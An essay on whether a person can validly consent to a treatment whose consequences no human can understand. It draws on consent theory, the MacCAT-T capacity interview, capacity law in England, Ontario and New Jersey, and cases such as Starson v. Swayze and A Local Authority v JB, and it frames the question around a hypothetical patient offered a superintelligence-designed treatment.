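# Competence to Consent When No Human Can Understand the Consequences

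## What consent requires and why incomprehensible consequences are a problem

To consent is to permit someone to do something that would otherwise wrong you. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that an adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to their own body, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. CancerNetwork's *Decisional Capacity Determination in Patients With Cancer* traces how this right, which at first did not depend on the patient understanding anything, grew to include a right to understand the decision. In 1957, another court required physicians to disclose the facts needed for an "intelligent consent."

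Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared this power to magic, since a nod can remove a barrier to someone else's action. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes her best-known line: "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake." Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, says that consent of this kind releases people from duties. Consent is valid when it succeeds in doing this. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, give a formal definition, in which a person P's act A is valid consent to φ if and only if, by doing A, P waives her right against φ. Validity is separate from blame. A doctor with good reason to think that a patient has agreed may do nothing wrong by going ahead, even if the consent was in fact invalid.

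### The five elements

Writers on medical consent usually list five elements. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, set them out as conditions on a person who consents to an intervention:

1. Disclosure: she receives a thorough account of the intervention.
2. Comprehension: she understands that account.
3. Voluntariness: she acts free of others' control.
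4. Competence: she is fit to make this decision.
5. Consent: she actually agrees.

Faden and Beauchamp think this is a poor definition because it grew out of medical convention and malpractice law and, like them, puts too much weight on what doctors tell people. A physician who undergoes a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent without anyone telling her anything. In their view, disclosure matters mainly because it is how people usually come to understand what they are consenting to.

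They also require more than a "yes" for the fifth element. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't authorized anything, and a patient who gives in to a doctor's order may not have either. A person who authorizes something takes on some responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to proceed, and she has to understand that she is doing both.

Authorization in this sense differs from consent that satisfies an institution's rules, and either can occur without the other. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, nineteen-year-old Carol thinks hard and agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Faden and Beauchamp also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent as long as a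 reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient did not. A legislature could therefore make signatures count as legally valid consent to a treatment that nobody understands, but that would leave open whether the signer had released anyone from a moral duty.

### Competence as a gate

Competence differs from the other elements of consent because it determines whose consent a doctor should seek. Faden and Beauchamp call it a gatekeeping concept. Competent people decide for themselves, and others have to accept their decisions, even if they think them foolish. Someone else decides for people who are not competent. According to Hawkins and Charland (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, this is usually a family member, and that person may approve a treatment that the patient is refusing. Clinicians look for four abilities: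 understanding information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning with it, and expressing a choice.

Faden and Beauchamp argue that competence is the ability to perform a task, so anyone who calls a person incompetent has to specify the task. Some patients can decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not about a technologically complicated one, and the same patient may be able to decide one week but not the next. Although this ability comes in degrees, the decision about whether someone is competent must be yes or no, as Hawkins and Charland explain, because nobody can "sort of" have the final say. Somebody has to choose which abilities count, how much of each is enough and how to test for them, and Faden and Beauchamp treat all of these choices as value judgments.

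Hawkins and Charland report general agreement that a theory of competence must count most ordinary adults as competent most of the time, and that failing to do so is reason enough to reject it. This requirement comes from a commitment to let people run their own lives, even badly, rather than from measurements of how much adults can understand.

### Being able to understand and having understood

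Competence includes the ability to understand, so a patient can be competent without having understood what they were told. Millum and Bromwich give the example of Miguel, a man with advanced lung cancer. His oncologist tells him about an early trial of an experimental vaccine, gives him a form that sets out the risks, talks him through the main points and leaves time for questions. Miguel happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. He is surprised to hear that there are any, because he had assumed that the vaccine was safe since she is a doctor. Miguel did not comprehend the risks, though nothing in the example suggests that he lacked the ability to.

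The two failures call for different remedies. When a competent person cannot make an informed choice because of what Faden and Beauchamp call "eliminable ignorance", others must supply the missing information. When the person is incompetent, the information goes to a third party, who decides. The first remedy works only if information can remove the ignorance, and the second assumes that the third party can understand what the person cannot. Neither covers ignorance that no explanation can remove and that every human third party would share.

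### Four obstacles to understanding

People fail to understand what will happen to them for quite different reasons, and the reasons bear differently on consent.

Sometimes another person withholds the facts, as when a doctor conceals a bad prognosis or states it in Latin so that the patient won't understand. Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, reports broad agreement that lies and deceit of this sort violate the requirement of informed consent. There are disputed exceptions, and most philosophers who have considered the question would let a doctor withhold some information when hearing about a symptom is likely to cause it. Otherwise the remedy is to tell the patient the facts in words she knows.

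Opacity means that reasons or effects are hidden, but a human could follow them if they were revealed. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, illustrates it with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing, subject to warnings about its limits. The court could not see how the program worked because its developer claimed trade-secret protection, but it was a simple statistical model that humans could readily understand. COMPAS was opaque partly because the developer withheld what it knew. A large neural network is a purer example of opacity because often even its own engineers cannot read it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes institutions that already delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. In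 principle, disclosure or better interpretive tools could remove the opacity in all these cases.

A process is incomprehensible when people cannot understand it even with full access to it. Rost writes that the operations involved exceed what human minds can follow, even when the whole process is laid open. A judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader can get through it because the reader and the judge have the same kind of mind. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that one could convert any AI into a large decision tree made only of "if" statements. A person could read every line of that tree and still not understand it as a whole.

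Yampolskiy's formal definition is too broad to use for consent, though. It counts a decision as incomprehensible when no human can *completely* understand a fully accurate explanation of it, so even a blood test might qualify. Millum and Bromwich point out that neither party may be able to understand a molecular-level description of a blood draw, and nobody thinks this invalidates the patient's consent. Incomprehensibility is a problem for consent only if the part that can't be understood matters to the decision.

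It also matters whether the incomprehensible part is an AI's reasoning or the effects of what it proposes. Rost and Yampolskiy both focus largely on reasoning. That makes sense for Rost, who asks whether a superintelligence could govern legitimately, because citizens are owed reasons. A patient's consent depends more on effects. If a system finds a drug by a route that no chemist can retrace, but the drug only lowers blood pressure, the patient can understand well enough what she is agreeing to. The hard case is when she cannot understand the effects themselves.

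Lastly, there are facts that no one knows, including whoever or whatever proposes the act. The trial of Miguel's vaccine is meant to discover some of them. This kind of ignorance seems to be the least serious problem for consent. Eyal notes that ignorance of side effects does not count against informed consent when it results purely from the early stage of the research.

A patient may accept effects that nobody knows, but effects that no human can understand differ in two ways, even if they look much the same to the patient. First, the researchers running a vaccine trial share the patient's ignorance, whereas a superintelligence may know exactly what it is proposing. This creates the same imbalance of knowledge as withholding information, even though nobody is withholding anything. Second, an unknown side effect of a vaccine would probably be something a physician could examine and name,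 such as a fever or a failing liver, so a patient who accepts that risk has a rough idea of the range of possible effects. With incomprehensible effects she may not have even that, which seems the more serious difference.

Incomprehensible consequences resemble experiences that a person cannot imagine in advance. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023) argues that the usual principle of informed consent handles such experiences poorly. But someone who has such an experience at least learns what it is like, whereas a person might live through an incomprehensible change without learning anything about what had changed.

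### Mara's choice

Mara is an invented patient. She is an adult who would pass any clinical test of competence, and she has a disease that will kill her if untreated. Her doctors offer a standard treatment that 60 in 100 patients survive, with side effects they can list. A superintelligence, meaning an artificial system far more capable than any human in nearly all fields, has designed another treatment and estimates her chance of survival with it at 95 in 100. The new treatment would also change her in other ways. The system can describe some of these changes, such as a month of fatigue, but others cannot be described in human concepts. It reports that the indescribable changes are substantial and that she would care about them if she could understand them. It answers every question she and her doctors ask, but none of its answers conveys what those changes are. Nobody is pressuring her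 to choose either way.

No one can say what these changes are, because any change a writer could describe would be one that humans can understand. Gut reactions to the case call for some caution, since readers may imagine a familiar change, such as a colder personality, and judge that instead.

Mara's case is designed to exclude the easier obstacles to consent. The system hides nothing, its predictions of what the treatment will do are correct, and her doctors may inspect its workings as much as they like. A real patient would also have to worry about whether the system was misleading her and whether 95 in 100 was right. Mara doesn't have those worries, but if she signs, she still takes on responsibility for changes that neither she nor anyone she could ask can name.

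### The argument

The puzzle can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person validly consents to an act only if she understands those of its consequences that matter to the decision.
2. A person is competent to decide about an act only if she is able to understand those consequences.
3. Some of the consequences that matter in the new treatment exceed what any human can understand.
4. If a person is not competent to make a decision, only someone who is competent to make it may authorize the act on her behalf.
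5. Therefore Mara cannot validly consent to the new treatment (from 1 and 3), she is not competent to decide about it (from 2 and 3), and no other human may authorize it for her (from 2, 3 and 4).

This argument applies to any patient in Mara's position. It would leave her with a 40 in 100 chance of dying instead of 5 in 100, because nobody could consent to the new treatment. It may also rule out consent to the standard treatment. Doctors ordinarily explain the alternatives to what they propose, and if valid consent requires understanding those too, Mara cannot validly consent to the standard treatment while the new one is on offer. Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, holds that someone who cannot alter others' obligations by consenting is not fully autonomous. If so, requirements that most bioethicists defend in the name of autonomy would reduce everyone's autonomy in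 this case.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 1 requires much less than full understanding, which no patient has ever had, but more than some philosophers require. Millum and Bromwich, for instance, think a person need only know that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are permitting.

Premise 2 depends on what Mara's task is. She cannot evaluate the changes themselves, but she may be able to decide whether better odds of survival are worth changes she will never understand. It is not obvious which of these is her task. The rule that most adults must count as competent most of the time does not help much yet, because adults could be incompetent to make one unusual decision and still be competent most of the time. The rule would start to constrain the answer if treatments like Mara's became ordinary medicine.

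Premise 3 is true of Mara by stipulation. Outside the example it is a prediction, and it could be false in a particular case even if Yampolskiy is right about superintelligence in general. Even when nobody can follow an effect in detail, a summary might still cover everything the patient cares about.

Premise 4 reflects the usual reason for turning to a third party, who is supposed to be able to do what the patient cannot. The premise does not require the third party to be human. If the other premises are true, the only candidates left are artificial systems, including the one that designed the treatment.

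## How clinicians test the capacity to decide

Under premise 2 of the argument about Mara, a competent person must be able to understand the consequences that matter. Clinicians have to apply some version of this requirement whenever they doubt that a patient can decide for herself. They look for four abilities, which come from a model that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988).

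Appelbaum and Grisso drew their model from law, not from a theory of the mind. Building on work by Loren Roth and colleagues, they sorted into four kinds the standards American judges had long used to decide whether particular patients could refuse surgery or drugs. *Constructing Competence* (Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, 2006) documents the match between the model and cases and statutes. In *In re Conroy* (1985), for example, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient may be incompetent because he cannot understand the information, evaluate the options or communicate a decision.

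### The four abilities

Expressing a choice means reaching a decision and making it known. A patient in a coma can't do this, and neither can someone who changes his mind so often that nobody can act on his answer.

Understanding means grasping the concepts in what the doctor discloses. Berg and colleagues define it narrowly, so a patient can understand the information without grasping her situation as a whole. Every American jurisdiction appears to require at least that a patient understand in this sense and make a choice.

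Appreciation means applying the information to oneself. In *Lane v. Candura* (1978), a Massachusetts court let a woman refuse the amputation of a gangrenous leg because she accepted that she had gangrene and would probably die without surgery. An Ohio court also let a woman with cancer of the uterus refuse treatment in favor of faith healing in *In re Milton* (1987). She wrongly believed that a well-known evangelist was her husband, but she knew that she was ill and likely to die.

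Reasoning is the ability to use the information logically to compare the options in light of one's own preferences. In *United States v. Charters* (1987), a federal appeals court said judges should ask whether a patient had followed a rational process in refusing antipsychotic drugs. Courts and legislatures include reasoning in their standards less often than the other abilities, and Berg and colleagues think it is the hardest to measure.

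A patient can have one of these abilities without another. The man in *In re Roe* (1992) understood the risks of taking antipsychotic medication, but he denied that he was mentally ill and so did not appreciate the risks of refusing it. Berg and colleagues imagine a patient who turns down a treatment because he believes it will shrink him to microscopic size. He lacks appreciation, but his reasoning is fine, since anyone who believed that would refuse. Another patient might understand and appreciate everything but be unable to work out which option fits her preferences, or might weigh the options well but be too torn to choose.

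None of the four abilities requires the patient to make a sensible choice. Berg and colleagues deliberately leave that out because assessors would tend to judge a choice by what most patients choose, which would count against anyone with unpopular preferences.

### A MacCAT-T interview

Grisso and Appelbaum's first instruments for measuring these abilities were built for research and were too long for ordinary clinical use. The shorter version is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). *The MacCAT-T* (1997) reports a trial of the tool with 40 patients recently hospitalized with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 matched people without mental illness. According to *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007), the MacCAT-T is the most widely used instrument of its kind and takes an experienced interviewer about 20 minutes.

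Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021) describe their use of it in unusual detail in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*. They interviewed 76 people in Japan who had Alzheimer's disease and were about to start an anti-dementia drug. Before the interviews, they wrote a script listing the facts a patient should understand. The facts about the disease were the diagnosis, brain shrinkage, memory loss, the growing difficulty of living independently and the slow course of the illness. Other lists covered the drug, its main benefits and its main risks, such as nausea and insomnia.

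The interviewer first tells the patient these facts and asks him to repeat them in his own words. Kato and colleagues' interviewers explained the facts again when a participant could not answer adequately. The interviewer gives 2 points for an adequate answer, 1 for a partly adequate one and 0 for an inadequate one. He scores the patient's understanding of the disorder, the treatment, and the treatment's benefits and risks separately, so the total for understanding runs from 0 to 6.

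Questions about appreciation come next. Appelbaum suggests asking what the patient believes is wrong with his health, what he believes the treatment is likely to do for him, and why. The appreciation subscale runs from 0 to 4, and the patient earns points for accepting that he has the disorder and that the treatment might help him, whether or not he agrees to it.

The interviewer also asks which option the patient prefers and how he arrived at it. Reasoning is scored from 0 to 8 on four items: whether he identifies the consequences of treatment, compares the alternatives, anticipates effects on his everyday life, and reaches a choice that follows from his own explanation. Stating a choice clearly earns up to 2 points. The interviewer doesn't add the subscale scores together, and no official cut-off separates competent from incompetent patients.

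### From scores to a judgment

Suppose Walter, who is 72, has kidney failure. His doctor recommends dialysis, and the alternative is care that relieves his symptoms but will not keep him alive for long. Walter refuses dialysis, and his interview goes as follows.

| Subscale | Item | Walter's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Disorder | His kidneys have nearly stopped working and waste is building up in his blood | 2 |
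| | Treatment | A machine would clean his blood three times a week | 2 |
| | Benefits and risks | He would live longer; he forgets the risk of infection, even after a second explanation | 1 |
| Appreciation | Disorder | He agrees that this is happening to him | 2 |
| | Treatment | Dialysis might give him some time, but he doubts it would do much for him | 1 |
| Reasoning | Consequences | Without dialysis he will die sooner | 2 |
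| | Comparison | He lists what he dislikes about dialysis and barely mentions the alternative | 1 |
| | Everyday effects | He would lose three days a week and could rarely visit his daughter | 2 |
| | Consistency | His refusal follows from the reasons he gives | 2 |
| Choice | Choice | He clearly refuses | 2 |

Walter scores 5 out of 6 for understanding, 3 out of 4 for appreciation, 7 out of 8 for reasoning and 2 out of 2 for choice. The assessor still has to decide whether he may refuse dialysis, and asks why he expects so little from it.

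Walter might reply that his brother died after five months on it. When the assessor points out that his brother also had a failing heart, Walter agrees that he might do better, but says he would still rather not spend the time attached to a machine. His daughter confirms that he has talked this way for years, and he gives the same answers a few days later. The assessor would very likely find him competent.

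But he might reply that a few more years would make no difference, because nothing has been any good since his wife died and nothing will be again. He has stopped eating properly and barely sleeps. An assessor who heard this might treat him for depression and interview him again before accepting a refusal that will kill him, or might conclude that he isn't competent.

The scores are the same in both versions, so the assessor must use something else to tell them apart. Appelbaum thinks evaluators have to combine the scores with other evidence and should, if possible, assess a patient twice before finding him incompetent. They should also look for treatable causes, such as fever or sedation. He thinks only patients who perform at the very bottom of the range should count as incompetent. He would require better performance from someone making a life-and-death choice, though some writers reject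 this practice.

### How far assessors agree

Doctors who judge competence without a structured method agree very little. Appelbaum describes a study in which five physicians rated patients' competence from videotaped assessments. Their agreement was only 0.14 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply, agreement rose to 0.46.

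Agreement on MacCAT-T scores is much higher. *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research*, a review of such instruments, gives 0.80 as the usual minimum reliability for a clinical tool. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, report values between 0.93 and 1 for individual items in a sample of 39 psychiatric inpatients. *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time* gives a kappa above 0.946 for patients in a secure hospital. But the raters in that hospital interviewed patients jointly, so they scored the same answers to the same explanation. Two assessors who each wrote their own explanation might agree less. They could also agree on every score and still disagree about whether a patient like Walter is competent.

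There are several alternatives to the MacCAT-T. Moye, Karel and colleagues (2007) published a manual for one called the Assessment of Capacity to Consent to Treatment. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024) introduced another, the Evaluation of Informed Consent to Treatment scale (EICT). The EICT covers how patients usually approach medical decisions, whereas the MacCAT-T covers only the decision at hand.

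Di Fazio and colleagues compared the EICT with the judgment of five clinicians: a psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anesthetist and a medico-legal doctor. Each clinician conducted unstructured interviews with 34 outpatients with schizophrenia and rated every ability from 0 to 100. The clinicians' ratings varied widely, and their correlations with the EICT were weak or not significant, but the EICT correlated solidly with the MacCAT-T.

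Di Fazio and colleagues conclude that clinicians need standardized tools to support their judgment. But the study's design probably exaggerates the disagreement, because each specialist used a scenario from their own field. Since competence depends on the task, two doctors who rated the same patient differently could both be right. The correlation between the two instruments doesn't show that either identifies the right patients. Appelbaum notes that there is no clear standard to check them against, and that different instruments classify different people as impaired.

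### What patients score

The largest early study is Grisso and Appelbaum's *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (1995). They used their research instruments to test 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with angina, as well as 249 people from the community matched to the patients by age, sex, race and social background. They set the cut-offs for "impaired" understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5% of any community group would fall below them, and chose a very low score as the cut-off for appreciation.

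About 52% of the patients with schizophrenia scored as impaired on at least one of understanding, appreciation and reasoning, compared with 12% of the angina patients. Among the patients with depression, 22 of 92 (24%) did. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, report that 5 of these 22 were impaired on understanding, 11 on appreciation and 7 on reasoning. These add up to 23, so hardly any of the 22 were impaired on more than one measure. If each ability were harder than the one before, patients impaired on understanding would usually have been impaired on the others too.

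Grisso and Appelbaum warn against reading these numbers as rates of incompetence. Scores below the cut-offs are rare in the community, but they aren't necessarily too low for a treatment decision. But doctors kept some of the sickest patients out of the study, so serious impairment is probably more common than the results suggest. Every group understood more when the interviewer explained the treatment a second time, in parts. The average score for patients with depression rose from 6.6 to 8.0 out of 10. A patient who gives a poor first answer may therefore only need a better explanation.

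People whose competence nobody has questioned can also do poorly. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports telephone interviews with 56 patients at two German university hospitals in 2023 and 2024. All had advanced lung, esophageal or liver cancer and had consented to treatment but not yet started it. On average they scored 3.33 out of 6 for understanding, 3.46 out of 4 for appreciation and 4.84 out of 8 for reasoning. Many didn't know whether their cancer was curable, and hardly any mentioned that they could choose care that only relieved their symptoms.

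The patients with Alzheimer's disease in Kato and colleagues' study averaged 3.5 for understanding, slightly higher than the cancer patients. But the Japanese interviewers kept their script short and repeated it when necessary, and deciding whether to start an anti-dementia drug is simpler than choosing how to treat a fatal cancer, so the scores don't show that people with dementia are better at making medical decisions. A score measures how well someone has understood one explanation of one decision, which is a good reason not to have a universal cut-off.

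Berg and colleagues say that the MacArthur instruments can test a patient's ability to understand and her actual understanding at the same time. A high score is therefore good evidence of ability, but a low score could have several causes. Miguel, for example, might well have scored low a week after he joined the vaccine trial.

### Emotion and values

Critics often say that the MacCAT-T concentrates on thinking and neglects feeling. Van Elburg, Danner and colleagues (2021) argue that emotion strongly influences the treatment decisions of patients with severe anorexia nervosa. Depression raises similar worries. Hindmarch and colleagues describe Halpern's argument that a depressed patient can be so certain of a bleak future that no evidence affects what she expects from treatment. Meynen also thinks that depression distorts a person's sense of what could still happen to her.

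Grisso and Appelbaum have an answer to both, because their definition of appreciation already covers people who fail to see how the facts apply to them "because of cognitive deficits or emotional states". Halpern's and Meynen's patients both lack appreciation. Poor appreciation also accounted for most of the diminished capacity in the study of severely ill adults with anorexia that van Elburg and colleagues discuss. The remaining criticism is that two items worth 4 points are a crude measure of something this important. Hindmarch and colleagues agree that the problem of measuring appreciation in depression is unsolved.

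Emotion can affect the other scores too. Kato and colleagues found that patients with anxiety did worse on every subscale, averaging 2.6 for understanding against 3.8 for the other patients. But Sommerlatte and colleagues found no significant link between distress and MacCAT-T scores in their smaller sample. Assessors who use the tool to inform a judgment seem to take mood into account. In one study that Hindmarch and colleagues review, assessors found that 31% of 67 inpatients with depression lacked capacity. In another, more severely depressed patients were much more likely to lack it.

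Elliott's objection is harder to answer. He describes depressed research subjects who understand the risks and know they apply to them, but don't care what happens to them. Such a person could get full marks on a capacity test. Elliott would therefore also require people to have some minimal concern for their own welfare and to make decisions that are authentically theirs.

This does seem to be a gap in the test, but it is hard to fill without letting assessors reject values they dislike, which Berg and colleagues wanted to avoid. Goldberg suggests checking whether a decision fits the patient's own story about her illness. Miller Tate replies that people with severe anorexia would easily pass, because the illness has shaped the values in the story. Tests of emotion and values may be worth having, but nobody seems to have one that would fail Elliott's patients without also failing unconventional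 people.

### The assessor needs the answers

Before a MacCAT-T interview can be scored, someone has to decide what a good answer would be. Kato and colleagues wrote their script, tried it on nine people, compared different psychologists' scores and drew up a scoring manual. The version for research consent is similar. Karlawish, quoted in Relias Media's *Tool measures capacity of Alzheimer's patients to give consent for research*, explains that it comes without ready-made questions and answers, so the interviewer has to add the relevant information about the trial.

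Understanding a treatment takes more than knowing a list of facts. Berg and colleagues ask whether a patient who knows that bypass surgery should relieve her chest pain must also know that it works by sending blood around a blocked artery. Someone who understands the operation has to decide whether she needs to know that. Appelbaum requires evaluators either to explain the treatment themselves or to be present while the patient's doctor explains it, since they can't assume anyone has told the patient what she needs to know.

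Some of these abilities take more knowledge to assess than others. Anyone can tell whether a patient has stated a choice. An assessor who knows little about the drug can still see that the man who fears shrinking is reasoning logically, but she would need to know what the drug does to tell whether he has identified its real consequences. To assess appreciation, she has to know what is wrong with the patient and what the treatment is likely to do, or she can't distinguish a delusion from a reasonable doubt. Her assessment of understanding depends entirely on her knowledge, because she scores it by comparing the patient's account with a correct one.

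An assessor could test Mara on her disease, her chances of survival and the month of fatigue, and she would do well. If he left out the indescribable changes, she would pass a test on only part of the treatment. He could instead tell her that the treatment will change her in ways that nobody can describe and that she would care about. Mara could put this in her own words and earn 2 points, but that would show only that she understood the warning. No human assessor could test her on the changes themselves, because he wouldn't know which answers were right.

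## How the law defines capacity and the consequences a person must grasp

No human assessor could judge how well Mara understands the indescribable changes, but the law might not require it. The law sets the standard for deciding whether a patient has capacity, and it limits both what she must understand and which failures to understand count against her. In England and Wales the standard is in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers money and care arrangements as well as medical treatment.

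### The Mental Capacity Act

Under section 1, everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it, and a court decides any dispute on the balance of probabilities. Nobody may treat him as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed. An unwise decision is not enough by itself to show that he is unable to decide. Walter's doctors might think it foolish of him to refuse dialysis because he dislikes being attached to a machine, but his refusal alone would not entitle them to find that he lacks capacity.

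Under section 2, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain makes him unable to decide. A woman with dementia who can still make the decision therefore has capacity, and so does a healthy man who can't make up his mind. The impairment can be temporary. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for residents, lists illness, disability, drugs and alcohol as the kinds of cause the Act is designed for.

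Section 3 defines the inability. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it looks at how the person makes the decision. He fails if he can't do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision

This is close to the four abilities clinicians look for, though it adds retention and omits appreciation. A patient who can't believe that the facts apply to him would presumably have trouble using or weighing them. If Walter thought that nothing could ever be good again, the question would be whether depression had stopped him from weighing what a few more years might bring. It would matter less that he kept forgetting the infection risk, since a person who retains information only briefly may still be able to decide.

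The law also treats the patient as able to understand the relevant information if he can understand an explanation suited to his circumstances, for instance in simple language or with pictures. That information "includes" the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding at all. In practice this limits what he has to understand, because nobody can expect a patient to know about a side effect that no one could have predicted. But the word "includes" leaves room for other relevant information.

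### Ontario and New Jersey

Ontario's *Health Care Consent Act, 1996* has a shorter test, under which a person is capable if she is able to understand the relevant information and able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision or lack of decision. Ontario also presumes that people are capable, and others may rely on that presumption unless they have reasonable grounds to think otherwise. Runnymede Healthcare Centre's *Informed Consent to Treatment* (2026), guidance from a Toronto hospital, tells staff not to give a capable person treatment that she refuses, even if it would keep her alive.

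Neither Ontario's wording nor New Jersey's formula from *In re Conroy* mentions impairment. The New Jersey formula covers understanding, evaluating and communicating, and is not expressly limited to foreseeable consequences.

These differences seldom matter for adults, because an adult who can't understand an ordinary medical decision nearly always has an illness or injury that explains it. They are easier to see with children. A healthy four-year-old has no disorder, but she can't understand chemotherapy, so she fails Ontario's test as written. The English Act mostly avoids this problem because it gives no one power over the care of children under 16.

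### Starson's refusal

Scott Starson had no formal training in physics, but he had published in the field, and physicists let him call himself a professor. He had been in and out of mental hospitals since 1985, most often with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In the late 1990s he was in an Ontario hospital under a 12-month detention order, after being found not criminally responsible for making death threats. His doctors proposed antipsychotic drugs, mood stabilizers and other medication, and he refused. Earlier drugs had dulled his thinking so much that he couldn't do physics. He said their normalizing effect "would be worse than death for me".

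Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board found Starson incapable because it thought he was in "almost total" denial of his disorder and did not appreciate the benefits of medication or the risk of getting worse without it. A judge overturned this finding. An appeal court upheld her decision, as did the Supreme Court of Canada, by six to three, in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003).

Justice Major, writing for the majority, had no doubt that Starson could understand the information, so the case depended on whether he could appreciate the consequences of his decision. A patient must be able to apply the information to his own circumstances and weigh the foreseeable risks and benefits. He must be able to recognize that he may be affected by his condition, but he doesn't have to accept his doctor's diagnosis or even regard the condition as an illness. Starson had told the Board that he had "exhibited things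 that would be considered manic" and that he had mental problems he still needed to work through. He also knew that the drugs were meant to slow his brain down, and he objected to that effect.

The evidence that Starson had misjudged the drugs was weak. One psychiatrist testified that only 60% of patients respond well to new treatment with drugs of this kind, and another said it was unclear whether treatment would let Starson function normally. Nobody at the hearing had asked Starson whether he understood the risk of getting worse.

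Major also distinguished the ability to appreciate consequences from actually appreciating them. A patient might fail to appreciate a risk because his doctor never explained it. The Board therefore had to find out why a patient failed to appreciate the consequences, and could find him incapable only if his mental disorder made him unable to appreciate them.

Chief Justice McLachlin and two colleagues dissented but accepted most of this. They agreed that the test concerned ability and that a patient may reject his diagnosis. But they thought Starson was denying more than a label, because he didn't see his symptoms as a problem relevant to the proposed treatment. They thought the Board's conclusion was reasonable and the courts should have let it stand. The majority seems right about the risk of getting worse, since it is hard to conclude that a man can't appreciate a risk nobody has asked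 him about. The dissent has a stronger point about denial, because a patient who admits every symptom but thinks none of them calls for treatment may be unable to see that he is ill, though he may instead have unusual values.

### Which facts JB had to understand

*Starson* was about what a patient must be able to do with the relevant information, while the UK Supreme Court's *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) was about which information is relevant. JB was an autistic man who wanted to have sex with women. According to the court's case page, experts reported that he understood the mechanics of sex and the risks of pregnancy and disease, but that his understanding of consent was lacking.

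The first judge asked whether JB could consent to sex, and held that he could. According to *A Local Authority v JB*, a summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, she thought it would be discriminatory to test in advance whether JB understood that his partner had to consent, because nobody tests other people on this, and that the criminal courts could deal with any offense afterwards. The Court of Appeal thought she had asked about the wrong decision. JB wanted to initiate sex, not just agree to it, so the question was whether he could decide to *engage in* sex, and the other person's consent was relevant to that decision.

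All five Supreme Court justices agreed with the Court of Appeal. Lord Stephens explained that a court must first identify the decision and the information relevant to it, and then ask whether the person can understand and use that information. If the person can't, the court then asks whether an impairment is the cause. The relevant information depends on the decision. The risk of pregnancy, for example, is irrelevant to sex between two women. Foreseeable consequences also include harm to other people.

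JB's lawyers objected that these ideas were too vague and that the test set him up to fail. Lord Stephens replied that JB needed to understand only that the other person must be able to consent and must in fact consent throughout. JB didn't have to know the details of the criminal law, because people with full capacity don't think about those when they decide whether to have sex. Lord Stephens also thought it would undermine personal autonomy to make someone with a possible impairment foresee more consequences than people with full capacity do.

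The test therefore can't demand more than ordinary adults manage. But the court relied on a partner's consent being something everyone *must* think about, not simply on what ordinary adults happen to consider. Plenty of them presumably give a partner's consent too little thought.

### Consent without capacity

On June 2, 2026, the UK Supreme Court recognized a kind of consent that people can give even if they lack capacity. The case, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, concerned adults whose care arrangements may amount to confinement. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone deprived of liberty to safeguards, including a speedy court decision on whether the detention is lawful. A person who gives "valid consent" to being confined is not deprived of liberty under Article 5. Lawyers had generally taken the court's decision in *Cheshire West*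 (2014) to mean that people without the capacity to decide where to live could not give this consent.

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code of practice under which people who lack the capacity to decide about their care could still consent to their confinement, by expressing wishes and feelings that went beyond mere acquiescence. Seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that he could issue it, and they overruled *Cheshire West*. They held that a person may be able to give or withhold valid consent if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know, and to communicate, whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about this, nobody should infer that she has consented.

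Judges have begun to apply the ruling. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports that Judge Burrows has discussed it more comprehensively than any other lower court so far, in a judgment published around the start of September. Disability charities reacted with alarm, according to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law* (2026). Their worry is understandable, because a resident whose contentment counts as consent may lose the safeguards of article 5, and carers could mistake resignation for contentment.

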